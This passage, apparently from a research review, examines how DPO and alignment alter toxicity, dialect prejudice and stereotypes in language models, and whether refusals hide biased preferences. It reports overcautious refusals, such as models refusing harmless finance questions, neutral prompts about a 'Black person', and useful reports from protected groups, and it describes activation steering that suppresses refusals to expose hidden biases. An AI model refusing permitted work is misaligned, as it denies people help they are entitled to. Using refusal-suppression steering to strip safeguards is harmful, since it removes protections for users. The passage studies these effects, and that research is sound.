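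Most of DPO's effect came from small shifts in activity across all the neurons. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of them contributed less to the toxic direction and the rest contributed more, for a net reduction. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that contributed less into four groups, according to whether their value vectors pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether their activity was positive or negative before DPO. Patching all four groups lowered toxicity further than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, and nearly as far in Llama and Gemma. This result is partly built into the method, because the groups contain all the neurons that contributed less after DPO and leave out the rest.

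The two studies therefore differ on which neurons matter, but both found that DPO left the value vectors almost unchanged. Yang and colleagues say the harmful capabilities are "merely thinly masked". Lee and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty keeps the weights from changing much. The penalty applies to changes in the output probabilities, not directly to the weights, so small training steps may matter as much. Lee and colleagues also point to earlier experiments in which fine-tuning on synthetic tasks changed models mainly by adding "wrappers" in the late layers. Ordinary fine-tuning has no KL penalty, so old abilities may survive without one.

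### From toxicity to stereotypes

The toxicity results make it plausible that DPO would leave the weights underlying a stereotype mostly intact. The encoded association could still weaken, however, because many small shifts could together reduce the gap *g* between "nurse" and "electrician".

Toxicity is also easier to train away than stereotypes. A model can avoid much toxic text by making certain words less likely. That doesn't work for the stereotype that nurses are women, because "nurse" and "she" are both harmless words that the model needs. Training has to change how the probability of one word depends on the other, without affecting sentences such as "My sister is a nurse".

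The training pairs in both studies also isolated toxicity unusually well. Lee and colleagues generated the toxic continuations by pushing GPT-2 towards the same probe direction they used to find toxic neurons. In ordinary preference data, two answers may differ in length, accuracy and tone, and a stereotype may have little influence on which one a rater prefers. Yang and colleagues expect to find similar groups of neurons in a model trained with DPO to prefer unbiased content, but they left that experiment to future work.

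### Preference training and dialect prejudice

Without a study of that kind for stereotypes, the best evidence comes from comparing a model's outputs at successive stages of training. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B and measured its dialect prejudice with the method of Hofmann and colleagues. Because they did the training themselves, the starting model and the preference data are known, unlike in the comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5.

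They used DPO and two other preference methods, ORPO and RLOO, on Anthropic's dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. For each personality trait, they computed

association = average of log [*p*(trait | African American English) / *p*(trait | Standardized American English)]

over pairs of texts with the same meaning. A positive score means that the model links the trait more with African American English.

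Before training, Llama 3 linked both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral traits with Standardized American English. None of the three methods changed this pattern much. Overt associations, measured by naming racial groups, were easier to change.

After DPO, the covert scores were 0.175 higher on average, with a standard deviation of 0.031. Because the score is a logarithm, this rise makes a trait about 19% more likely after African American English, relative to the other dialect. But the rise was nearly the same for every trait, so it barely changed which traits were associated with which dialect. The overt scores fell much less evenly, by an average of 0.365 with a standard deviation of 0.232.

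When supervised fine-tuning came before DPO, covert scores changed by an average of only 0.053 and overt scores by −0.032. Barnhart and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning "calcifies" biases. The averages don't always support this, since covert scores for occupations changed more with prior fine-tuning (0.077) than without it (−0.022). But the standard deviations were smaller with prior fine-tuning in every test, so DPO rearranged the associations less.

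The researchers also tried training for three times as long, using two other preference datasets, and translating 74,806 examples into African American English. The covert pattern largely persisted in every case. Mistral 7B began with a different pattern, which also mostly persisted.

Meta's own Llama 3 Instruct, which had much more extensive training, came closer to treating all traits alike, but it linked almost all of them with Standardized American English. Barnhart and colleagues interpret this as a new bias. It might instead mean that the model is less likely to use *any* trait word after a text in African American English.

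The formula predicts changes roughly this small if the preference data contain little relevant to dialect. Raters who compare answers for harmlessness may never see two that differ in their attitude to a speaker's dialect, which would leave the reward gap near 0. So the experiment doesn't show that preference training can't reduce covert prejudice. The researchers also used LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. They acknowledge that training the whole model might have changed the biases more.

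### Bias in the reference model

The formula multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so any bias in that model carries over unless the rewards counteract it. In *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects transgender, nonbinary and other gender-diverse people by comparing four base models with versions that had undergone supervised fine-tuning (SFT), DPO or both.

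The models continued 90,000 prompts such as "Alex is genderfluid and", and a classifier labelled how each continuation portrayed the person. The table gives the percentage of negative portrayals for gender-diverse identities minus the percentage for binary ones.

| Model | Base | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
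| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

DPO alone reduced the gap in both Pythia models, barely changed it in Llama 7B and more than doubled it in Llama 13B. When supervised fine-tuning came before DPO, the final gap was larger than in the base model for three of the four models. In Llama 13B, nearly all of that increase came from the supervised stage, and DPO preserved it.

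Ovalle and colleagues suggest that this may happen when developers use preference data for supervised fine-tuning. Preference datasets include insults and stigmatizing content to show the model how to respond. DPO learns from the contrast between a good response and a bad one, but supervised fine-tuning shows the model only the preferred answers, so it may learn to reproduce any harmful content in them. This is a hypothesis, because the researchers didn't separate the effect of the data from that of biases the models already had.

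The classifier may also overstate the stereotyping. In one example, DPO led Llama 13B to describe a bigender person who fears being fired if her bosses find out. The classifier counts this as a negative portrayal, but a story can depict discrimination without endorsing it. The shift still matters if the model responds to neutral prompts about these people with stories of hardship much more often than before.

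The researchers also looked for bias in the implicit rewards. They took stigmatizing sentences, such as one that calls a group unfit for professional work, and wrote one version about a gender-diverse identity and another about a binary one. Training favoured the version with the higher implicit reward. Without bias, each version should have the higher reward in about half of the 15,600 comparisons. In Llama 13B, the gender-diverse version had the higher reward 74.4% of the time after DPO alone and 91.5% after both stages. In Pythia 2.8B, the figures were 57.7% and 50.7%.

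A sentence can have a higher implicit reward without having become more likely. Training may have made both versions less likely but reduced the gender-diverse one by less. The implicit rewards also don't always match what the models write. In Pythia 6.9B, DPO alone reduced the gap in negative portrayals, yet the implicit rewards favoured the stigmatizing sentence about the gender-diverse group in 71.6% of comparisons.

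Ovalle and colleagues then tested whether the aligned models had inherited these preferences from their reference models. In the Llama models, the correlation between the aligned and reference models' preferences was positive but at most 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. In the Pythia models, it was negative or near 0. Inheritance is therefore weak on this measure, and much of the bias in the implicit rewards must come from elsewhere, probably in part from the preference data.

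### Bias in the preference data

Raters can introduce a bias that the reference model didn't have. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) demonstrated this in *BA-DPO* by signing the answers in a preference dataset with first names that each signalled both a gender and a race. They then simulated 60 annotators, most of whom had some preference for answers signed with women's names and with typically Black names.

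The average planted bias was about 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale, which means that an annotator choosing between two otherwise equally good answers picks the one signed by a woman 73% of the time. After DPO, Qwen2.5-0.5B signed with a woman's name 96% of the time, up from 50%, and with a typically Black name 99% of the time, up from 52%. Llama-3.1-8B changed by almost as much.

The objective can turn a moderate bias in the votes into an extreme one in the output, because a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the favoured name by *e*^(1/β). With β = 0.25, a name that began at 50% would reach 98%. DPO uses only which answer annotators chose, not whether they chose it for its content or for its signature.

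Ferrara and colleagues' remedy, bias-adjusted DPO, estimates how much annotators favour a given attribute and adds that estimate inside the loss. The estimate can then account for part of the voting pattern, so training pushes the model less towards favouring the name itself. The adjustment removed between 81% and 95% of the shift.

However, it's impossible to tell from votes alone how much of a shared preference is bias. If all annotators favour women's names equally, their votes look the same as if those names made the answers better. Someone has to decide how often the model should use women's names. By default, the method keeps the reference model's rate, including any bias in it, so even a correction for biased raters can leave a stereotype from pretraining in place.

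The experiment shows what biased votes could do, but it does not show how biased real annotators are. Ferrara and colleagues tested real annotators only on their preferences for longer answers and formatting, because they knew of no public dataset that identifies its annotators and includes names signalling race or gender. The *GenderAlign* audit did find some biased choices in real preference data. The names in this experiment were also unrelated to the content of the answers, so the models learned to favour a group rather than to link it with a trait.

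### Following one model through its training

OLMo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, allows a more direct comparison because its developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) prompted four checkpoints of the 7B model to write about workers in 15 occupations. The prompts did not state the workers' gender. The checkpoints were the base model and the models after supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers.

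The odds that the model wrote about a female worker were 2.31 times as high as the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after the last stage. Occupational stereotypes persisted, however, as male-dominated occupations were still the least likely to have a female worker.

The optimum formula shows how training can increase the share of stories about women while leaving occupational stereotypes in place. Suppose raters prefer stories about women equally strongly for every occupation, and this multiplies the odds that a story is about a woman by 3.14. An occupation that began with women in 50% of its stories would rise to 76%, and one that began at 2% would rise to 6%. Both shares would increase, but the ratio between the two occupations' odds would stay the same. The stereotype would weaken only if the reward favoured women more strongly in stories about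 carpenters than in stories about nurses.

The evidence that DPO itself caused some of the increase is limited. The estimates for the three later checkpoints have wide, overlapping margins of error. The base model was also given a first-person description to complete instead of an instruction, which could explain part of the jump from the base model to the next checkpoint. Gadhia and colleagues' regression assumes that each stage changes the odds by the same factor in every occupation, so it can't test whether the stereotypes weakened in some of them.

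Hiring decisions changed differently. In *Monocultural Biases* (2026), the coefficient for Black applicants fell from 0.020 in the OLMo 3 base model to approximately 0 after supervised fine-tuning, while age bias became significantly worse. DPO and the final stage had little further effect on either.

Other models seem to have acquired a racial preference that OLMo lost. Karvonen and Marks couldn't tell where their models' preference for Black and female applicants came from. According to the literature review in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), another study from the same year found that instruction-tuned models favoured these applicants, with much weaker effects in base models. This suggests that alignment is a source of the preference, but doesn't show which stage is responsible.

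The clearest evidence that the preference data matter more than the algorithm concerns a different tendency, a bias towards harmless options. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) looked for this bias in two 32B versions of OLMo. It appeared at the DPO stage in the Instruct version, whose preference data compared chat responses, but didn't appear in the Think version, whose DPO data compared stronger and weaker reasoning. If stereotypes behave similarly, DPO could preserve, reduce or add a stereotype, depending on which answers the raters preferred and whether the stereotype affected their choice.

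## Do refusals hide stereotyped preferences?

When a model has learned to refuse questions about stereotypes, its refusals don't show whether it has no preference between the groups or a strong one that would appear if it answered. Raters have no stereotyped answer to object to, and a fairness test may count the refusals as a sign that the model is unbiased.

### Recognising harm and refusing

In several open models, refusal depends on a recognisable signal in the activations. When researchers strengthen it, the models refuse even harmless requests. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked whether this signal is the same one the models use to recognise harm. They studied chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

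The models' mistakes were the most informative cases. Llama 3, for example, refused to answer "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", a harmless question about finance. At the last token of such a question, the activations resembled those for other harmless questions. A few tokens later, just before the reply, they resembled those for harmful requests that the model had refused. When a model answered a harmful request, the activations first resembled those for other harmful requests, then those for harmless requests that it had answered.

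The researchers also built a direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, and steered the models with each. After each request, they asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. Steering harmless requests towards harmfulness tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but steering them towards refusal mostly left it at "No". The refusal direction therefore didn't seem to make the model judge the requests harmful. It may just make negative words more likely, which would fit the researchers' view that it carries mostly surface cues.

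Zhao and colleagues call their result an existence proof, and it may not hold for larger models. It suggests that a model can refuse a question about race or gender without representing the question as harmful. It does not show whether a model needs stereotype knowledge to recognise a biased request.

Refusal may also involve more than a single signal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models, including refusals of hate speech and of requests with missing information. The directions associated with each kind differed, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, but strengthening any of them made the models refuse more requests of all kinds. The choice of direction mainly changed how the models worded their refusals.

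A single word may sometimes trigger a refusal. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral sentence-completion prompts in English and none in Swahili. In English, it refused 17.8% of the prompts about a "Black person". A refusal is therefore weak evidence that the model would otherwise have given a stereotyped answer.

### Measuring the answers behind refusals

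Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025), in *Silenced Biases*, tried to find out what models would answer if they refused less often. They wrote questions that ask a model to choose one of ten groups. One example asks which of ten nationalities is most likely to excel at being "a healthcare scammer".

The questions combine 30 descriptions of a person with 16 categories of groups, such as nationality, religion and age. Ten descriptions are favourable ("a promotable employee"), ten are unfavourable and ten are neutral ("a person who drinks water"). Each combination appears in ten wordings, for a total of 4,800 questions. Each question lists the groups in random order and has no option for declining to choose.

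The researchers asked ten chat models the questions, first normally and then with a change to the models' activations that reduces refusals. They counted an answer as valid if it named exactly one of the groups.

| Model | Valid answers, normal (%) | Valid answers, with fewer refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 19.63 | 100 |
| Llama-2-13B | 17.81 | 99.31 |
| Llama-3-8B | 64.42 | 97.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.25 | 99.98 |
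| Gemma-2B | 60.10 | 98.54 |
| Gemma-7B | 48.73 | 98.92 |
| Qwen-7B | 27.46 | 98.96 |
| Qwen-14B | 12.85 | 94.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.04 | 99.93 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 85.88 | 99.38 |

These shares count a question as answered if at least one of several runs gave a valid answer, so a single run would succeed less often. The newer Llama and Qwen models answered most questions without intervention. Refusals could hide many stereotyped preferences in Qwen-14B, but far fewer in Llama-3.1-8B.

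To measure fairness, the researchers used the demographic-parity difference. For a category *c* and a description *s*, it is

DPD(*c*, *s*) = the largest share of answers that any group receives − the smallest share

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about promotable employees. If it chooses one religion 28 times and the other nine religions 8 times each, the DPD is 0.28 − 0.08 = 0.20. If it chooses each religion 10 times, the DPD is 0. A model that chose at random would still score about 0.07 over 200 answers, because some groups would come up more often by chance.

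The DPD compares only the most and least chosen groups. If a model chose five religions 18 times each and the other five twice each, it would score only 0.16 despite nearly excluding half of them. The researchers therefore also computed the KL divergence from equal shares, which takes every group into account. It is about 0.13 for the first model and 0.37 for this one, so the two measures rank the models in opposite orders. Among the real Llama models, Llama-2-7B was the fairest by the DPD, but Llama-3-8B was the fairest by the KL divergence.

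All ten models departed from equal shares by a statistically significant amount. With refusals reduced, Qwen-14B chose "Muslim" disproportionately often for "terrorist". Llama-3.1-8B chose "Black" in 56% of its answers for a released prisoner likely to reoffend, compared with the 10% expected from equal shares. Himelstein and colleagues conclude that alignment suppresses such biases without eliminating them.

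### Did the intervention create the preferences?

An intervention strong enough to change whether a model answers might also change which group it chooses. Himelstein and colleagues checked for this in several ways.

They first checked a sample of the prompts they had used to design the intervention. Llama-3.1-8B classified all the sampled prompts as free of social bias, which makes it less likely that the intervention introduced a stereotype directly. However, a direction can overlap with a stereotype even if the prompts used to derive it have nothing to do with social groups.

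Lu and Rimsky had already found such an overlap in Llama 2 7B Chat. Their bias vectors for gender, race and religion all had a negative cosine similarity with the refusal vector, so pushing the model away from refusal could also push it towards stereotyped answers. This negative similarity was weakest for gender, and the model already completed prompts about gender in a biased way but refused those about race and religion.

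Despite the overlap, the model's output was no more biased than before when Lu and Rimsky weakened refusal alone. The model wrote generic continuations, such as that the person "worked as a doctor, lawyer, or engineer". When they only steered it towards stereotypes, it still refused. It produced more biased text when they did both. They used only a few prompts, but the result is a useful counterexample to the idea that every refusal hides a stereotype.

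Himelstein and colleagues also ran BBQ, an existing benchmark whose ambiguous questions give too little information to single out a person. In Llama-3.1-8B, the intervention left the bias scores mostly unchanged. The appearance score, for example, moved from 15.51 to 15.13. But refusals on these questions fell only from 73% to 69%, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when the intervention turns refusals into answers.

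When the researchers deleted BBQ's option for declining to choose, the normal model still refused 69% of the time. The intervention cut that to 37%, and the answers showed more extreme bias. The researchers see this as evidence that refusals had been hiding biases. But declining is the correct response to an ambiguous BBQ question, so without that option, any answer the model chooses is an unsupported guess.

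The best check tested whether a model's preferences stayed consistent across ten versions of the intervention. The sets of groups it chose overlapped by at least 75%. By contrast, two runs of a jailbreak, which adds text to a prompt to make a model comply, succeeded about equally often but produced clearly different preferences. So the preferences in *Silenced Biases* are probably not random noise from the intervention. But the ten versions share a method, so they could all produce the same distortion.

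Himelstein and colleagues also looked for the preferences without the intervention. They took questions Llama-2-7B had refused to answer and added either the answer it favoured after the intervention or one it didn't. The activations for the two kinds of answer formed separate clusters, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the model encodes the bias even when it refuses.

The clusters may reflect the words in the answers rather than a preference. If the favoured answers contain "Muslim" more often than the others do, the activations will differ whether or not the model has a preference. The separation was greatest in the first layer, where activations still depend mostly on the identity of each word. A better test would use every group name equally often in both sets of answers, so that only the pairing of group and description differed.

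The newer models also allow a simpler check. Llama-3.1-8B answered most of the 4,800 questions even without the intervention, so the researchers could see whether the intervention changed its choices. If it didn't, we could be more confident in the results for models that usually refuse.

### What a forced choice can show

Even if the intervention doesn't distort the answers, they might reflect knowledge of a stereotype rather than the model's own preference. A model that must choose a religion for "terrorist" may pick the one its training text most often associates with the word. The same model might ignore religion when assessing a visa application.

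The questions ask for an opinion, with phrases such as "In your opinion" or "who do you believe", and the neutral descriptions are a control. But a model may treat "who do you believe is most likely" as a request for its best guess about the world. To separate opinions from guesses, researchers could ask each question once about common stereotypes and once about the model's own judgement, then check whether the answers predict its decisions about individuals. Himelstein and colleagues warn that a model might identify a user's group and treat them differently, but their benchmark doesn't test this.

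A forced choice can also exaggerate a small preference. Suppose a model gives "American" a probability of 12% and each of the other nine nationalities slightly less than 10%. If it always gives its most likely answer, it will choose "American" every time. The DPD would then be 1, the largest possible value, even though the model barely distinguishes between the groups.

The uniform baseline causes a different problem, because equal shares aren't always fair or correct. In the politicians category, one of 16, Qwen2.5-14B chose Vladimir Putin as the likeliest "genocidal dictator" in 97% of its answers, and cited his actions in Crimea and Syria. The benchmark scores this judgement about one person's record as a departure from fairness. Himelstein and colleagues acknowledge that future versions could use baselines that depend on the context.

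Another category contains only arbitrary labels such as "Person A" and "Person B", which carry no stereotypes. The researchers report significant departures from equal shares "across all distributions". If that includes these labels, a significant result alone can't establish a social bias. It would be more informative to report how much further a model departs from equal shares for religions than for arbitrary labels.

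The study also didn't test base models, so it can't show that the preferences existed before alignment. Some look more like products of alignment. Llama-2-13B chose "nonbinary" for an honest healthcare patient in 91% of its answers, with the explanation that nonbinary people "often have to navigate multiple gender identities". That answer seems unlikely to come from a traditional stereotype in the pretraining data.

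Researchers could check this by giving the base and chat versions the same text and comparing how likely each version is to continue it with each of the ten groups.

### Stereotypes when models do answer

In *Redirected, Not Removed*, researchers at the company Enkrypt AI left refusals in place and varied the task. They tested seven models on seven tasks covering nine types of bias, including caste, accent and political party. Their stereotype score is

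stereotype score = stereotyped choices / answered prompts

They treat 0.5 as neutral. The refusal rate is a separate measure, because the score leaves out every prompt that the model refused.

When asked to choose which of two people should receive an opportunity, models refused 16.1% of the time on average, and 98.0% of their answers followed the stereotype. When asked to complete a sentence about one person, they refused 9.7% of the time and had an average score of 0.815. That score pools all the answers, about four fifths of which came from three models. Weighting each model equally would raise it to 0.90.

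| Task | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | Grok-4.1 (non-reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose who gets an opportunity | 0.910 | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Choose the more plausible sentence | 0.156 | 0.696 | 0.818 |
| Write a short comparison | 0.465 | 0.325 | 0.980 |
| Complete a sentence | 0.871 | 0.574 | 0.994 |
| Fill in a blank | 0.989 | 0.996 | 0.994 |
| Choose how a story continues | 0.149 | 0.245 | 0.259 |
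| Assign two people to two roles | 0.483 | 0.070 | 0.891 |

The paper classifies the first two tasks as explicit tests of bias and the last four as implicit ones, and claims that aligned models stereotype less on explicit tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 partly fits this claim, averaging 0.533 on the explicit tasks and 0.623 on the implicit ones. GPT-5.4-mini shows the opposite, averaging 0.848 and 0.471, and four of the seven models scored higher on the explicit tasks. The scores clearly depend on the task, but how obviously a task tests for bias doesn't explain the pattern well.

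The format of each task may explain more. In the plausibility task, which the paper also calls question answering, the model reads two versions of a sentence, each about a different group, and chooses the more plausible one. The version about the marginalised group always comes first. Claude Haiku's score of 0.156 means it chose the second version about 84% of the time, which could reflect resistance to the stereotype or a preference for the second option. Swapping the order would distinguish between these explanations.

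The story task offers three continuations, one of them neutral, so a model that chose at random would score about 0.33, not 0.5. All seven models scored low on this task, even though it counts as implicit. A neutral option may let a model avoid the stereotype without refusing.

The blank-filling task has the same weakness as the forced choices in *Silenced Biases*. Models must pick the most "contextually logical" group, and every model scored at least 0.989. Choosing "Brahmin" for a person others considered "pure and sacred" may only show that a model has learned how the caste system ranks people. The role task instructs models to follow "common societal perceptions", so a stereotyped answer may only show that the model followed instructions, as with Bouchouchi and colleagues' 1950s prompt. GPT-5.4-mini followed the stereotype in only 7% of its answers to the role task.

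The paper concludes that the associations remain intact beneath the models' answers, but it infers this from behaviour alone. The blank-filling scores show that the models can still use these associations, but they don't measure how strong the associations are.

### Refusals that treat groups differently

Refusal rates from the blank-filling task are better evidence for the suppression account. For caste, models refused 8.7% of prompts with negative descriptions and 1.0% of those with positive ones. For race, the rates were 13.6% and 3.4%. When the models answered, they nearly always followed the stereotype in both cases. The refusals therefore block some insults to low-status groups but let through most of the flattering associations with high-status groups, although both express the same hierarchy.

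*FairI Tales* (2025), a study of bias in Indian contexts, also found that models tended to refuse more often in negative scenarios. But most of the models it tested rarely refused, so refusals could explain only a small part of their apparent fairness.

Refusals can also depend on which group a request mentions. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), every model refused requests mentioning Jews or Muslims most often and requests mentioning Taoists least often. A benchmark that counts every refusal as fair would miss this difference. Excluding refusals from the score can also mislead, because the score may then compare groups on different sets of answered prompts.

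A refusal can itself harm the people involved. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) found in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* that models often refuse reports from people described by a protected attribute such as race or gender, and so discard useful information. The losses fall disproportionately on the groups that alignment is supposed to protect. Telling the models to be careful made them refuse more and worsened the results, while scoring their trust in the reports against verified outcomes improved the results and reduced the information lost.

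## Can alignment make a model represent race less?

A safeguard against racial bias can only work if the model detects that a prompt may be about race. Sun and colleagues argue that alignment makes Llama 3 less likely to do so when the wording is ambiguous, so the safeguard fails to stop biased answers. They tested this using the words "black" and "white", which can name races or colours, and three stereotypes that link Black people to bad qualities, guilt and weapons.

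### Word pairs and direct questions

The researchers gave 9,232 prompts to the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 70B, which had the same pretraining. The implicit prompts adapt the word association test from Bai and colleagues. One lists "walkman" and "grenade", with instructions to write "black" after one and "white" after the other. In the matching explicit prompt, the model rates how far it agrees that white is more related to one object and black to the other.

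An implicit answer counts as biased if the model pairs "black" with the negative word. A model that chose at random would do this half the time, so 50% is neutral. For explicit prompts, the neutral score is 0%, because an unbiased model should reject every statement they contain.

Alignment cut explicit bias from 49.6% to 8.1% but raised implicit bias from 64.1% to 91.4%. Sun and colleagues then varied the implicit prompts. When they replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model scored 38.5%, leaning against the stereotype. When they added the instruction "Consider black and white purely as colors", it scored 93.6%, almost the same as without the instruction.

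The score could have risen from 64.1% to 91.4% without the association growing stronger. The researchers recorded only the model's most likely answer, so a slight but consistent preference produces a high score. The base model may also have followed the instructions less reliably. If it answered at random on 72% of the prompts and put "black" with the negative word on the other 28%, it would score 28% + 36% = 64%. An aligned model with the same association that answered at random on only 17% of the prompts would score about 91%. The base model's 49.6% on explicit prompts is also close to what random answers would give.

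The explicit prompts are also more clearly about race. One wording uses "white people" and "black people", while its implicit counterpart has only "white or black". The gap between the two kinds of prompt may therefore come partly from how clearly they refer to race, as well as from how direct the questions are. That fits the researchers' explanation, but it makes the comparison less closely matched than they intended.

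### Does the model read "black" as a colour?

To find out which meaning the models represent, Sun and colleagues used activation patching on the smaller Llama 3 8B models. The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model "What does something refer to? Choose one: race or color." and record the probabilities it gives to "race" and "color".
2. Run the model on a word association prompt and save the activations at "black" and "white" from each layer.
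3. Run the question again, but replace the activation at "something" with a saved one, and record the new probabilities.
4. Average the change in each probability over all the layers from which the activations came.

They chose "something" as the placeholder because it left the two answers most nearly balanced. If Δ*P* is the average change in a probability, then

race-blind score = Δ*P*(color) − Δ*P*(race)

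For example, if patching raised the probability of "color" by 0.10 and lowered that of "race" by 0.09, the score would be 0.19. A positive score means the activation points more towards colour than race, and a negative score means the reverse.

| Words in the prompt | Base, implicit | Aligned, implicit | Base, explicit | Aligned, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "black" and "white" | −0.022 | 0.188 | −0.051 | 0.005 |
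| Names | −0.038 | −0.345 | −0.042 | −0.334 |
| "black" and "white" purely as colours | −0.022 | 0.189 | −0.030 | 0.096 |

In the aligned model, the ordinary implicit prompts score almost exactly the same as those that specify colours. Their scores also correlate at 0.944 across layers. Names shift the score far in the other direction, so the model can still represent race.

The base model's results are harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues take its near-zero scores to mean that it represents both senses about equally. But its implicit score is −0.022 whether or not the prompt identifies the words as colours, and names lower it only to −0.038. Names such as "DeShawn" aren't colours, so a test that worked well on this model should have scored them much lower. Perhaps the base model can't use the patched activation to choose between "race" and "color" because it had no training in answering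 questions. The patching results are good evidence that the aligned model represents the words as colours, but they don't establish that alignment *reduced* the racial reading.

A second method, SelfIE, inserts an activation into a prompt that asks the model to explain it in free text. GPT-4o first sorted the explanations into those about race, those about colour and those that made no sense, and at least two researchers checked each label. On implicit prompts, the average number of explanations about race fell by about 74%, from 96.44 in the base model to 24.75 in the aligned one.

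However, each model writes its own explanations, and alignment may have taught the aligned model to avoid writing about race. The aligned model also gave fewer racial explanations on explicit prompts (51.89, against 129.64 for the base model), so the drop isn't limited to ambiguous ones. Alignment also didn't make all such explanations safe. One from the aligned 70B model reads, "I'm not a racist, but I'm a white supremacist."

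### A safeguard with nothing to trigger it

Ordinary suppression of a racial stereotype works only if the model first represents race. Sun and colleagues propose that the aligned model barely activates the racial meaning of "black" in these word lists, so suppression isn't triggered and the negative association reaches the output.

The researchers inferred the safeguard from the low bias on explicit prompts and on prompts with names, but didn't locate it. Those results come from the 70B model, while the patching scores come from the 8B model. The aligned 8B model gave biased answers to 61.1% of the explicit prompts, compared with 8.1% for the 70B model. The 8B model was less likely to read "black" as a colour on explicit prompts than on implicit ones, yet it still usually gave a biased answer to the explicit ones. The researchers therefore looked for the mechanism in a model that mostly lacked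 the safe behaviour they wanted to explain. Running the patching test on the 70B model would show whether both findings hold in the same model.

### Making the racial meaning stronger

If a model is biased because it fails to represent race, strengthening the racial meaning should reduce the bias. Sun and colleagues tried two ways of doing this in the aligned 8B model.

In the first, they ran the model on "Race: black and white." and saved its activations for the two colour words. They then used these to replace the activations for the same words in the implicit prompts, ten consecutive layers at a time. Implicit bias fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The link between "black" and weapons fell from 90% to as low as 57.5%, with negative words from 100% to 75%, and with guilt from 100% to 82.5%. These three low points average 71.7%, so the overall figure of 71.2% probably describes the best choice of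 layers, not a typical one.

Replacing activations in layers 5 to 14 reduced all three links, while replacing them after layer 18 had little or no effect. The model may resolve the meaning of "black" in early layers, so a later change would come after other parts of the network had already used the colour meaning.

But the replacement also removes information, because the new activations come from a different sentence and lack whatever the originals carried from the prompt. This loss alone could confuse the model and make its answers more random, which would also explain why its score fell from 97.3% towards 50%. Injecting activations from "Color: black and white." would be a simple test, but the paper doesn't report this control. If the score fell just as far, the racial meaning wouldn't be responsible.

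In the second intervention, the researchers changed the model's weights by fine-tuning it with LoRA on 431 examples, written by GPT-4o, in which an ambiguous prompt receives an answer about race. The model's implicit bias was 42.3% after training the first 20 layers and 58.7% after training the last 12. Randomness alone wouldn't normally take the score below 50%, so the 42.3% score is stronger evidence than the injection result. The comparison between early and late layers is less clear because the early version also trained more layers.

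But the training examples taught more than the racial meaning of "black". In one, the answer states that White and Black employees often experience workplace ethics policies differently because of "disparities in enforcement and corporate bias". A model trained on such text learns both to read "black" as a race and to bring up discrimination, and either could make it avoid pairing "black" with "guilty". Examples that used the racial meaning in neutral sentences, such as census descriptions, would isolate the effect of learning that meaning.

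Sun and colleagues also checked whether the fine-tuning had made the model more biased on explicit questions. It had the opposite effect:

| Layers trained | Explicit bias (%) | BBQ, biased answers (%) | No clear answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1 | 46.5 | 0.7 |
| Early | 11.5 | 26.4 | 3.7 |
| Late | 15.1 | 40.7 | 17.4 |
| All | 0.5 | 31.1 | 16.8 |

The last column counts responses in which the model made a relevant positive remark but didn't choose an answer, even when the prompt gave it enough information. Late-layer training reduced biased answers on BBQ by 5.8 percentage points but raised these non-answers by 16.7 points, so that improvement may be mostly evasion. Early-layer training reduced biased answers by 20.1 points and raised non-answers by only 3.0 points. Sun and colleagues warn that strengthening racial associations could have side effects in tasks they didn't test.

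### Is the 91.4% a measure of racial bias?

One objection to these results is that if the aligned model reads "black" and "white" as colours, its answers may reflect what people associate with those colours. English speakers connect black with mourning and white with innocence, and many guns are black. A model asked which colour goes with "tragic" could therefore answer "black" without relying on any association with Black people.

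The colour condition supports this objection. When told to treat the words purely as colours, the model scored 93.6%, so the connotations of colours are enough to produce a score as high as 91.4%. The results with names also support it, because when the prompt was clearly about people, the model linked the negative words with the Black names less than half the time. Karvonen and Marks found a similar lean in hiring, where models favoured candidates with typically Black names.

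The explanation is also in tension with itself, because the better the evidence that the model doesn't represent race in these prompts, the less reason there is to attribute its answers to a stereotype about race. Sun and colleagues come close to acknowledging this when they write that the models relate the colour black to negative concepts and that the root causes of these associations remain unclear.

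They reply by defining bias from the perceiver's point of view. An association counts as biased if someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, whatever the speaker intended. This is a reasonable standard for outputs, because someone who sees a chatbot pair "black" with "criminal" has no way to know that the model treated "black" as a color. But a standard based on how readers interpret an answer can't show that a racial stereotype inside the model produced it. The standard also fits some stereotypes better than others, since most readers would see race in a link between "black" and "felon", but fewer would see it in a link between "black" and "sorrowful".

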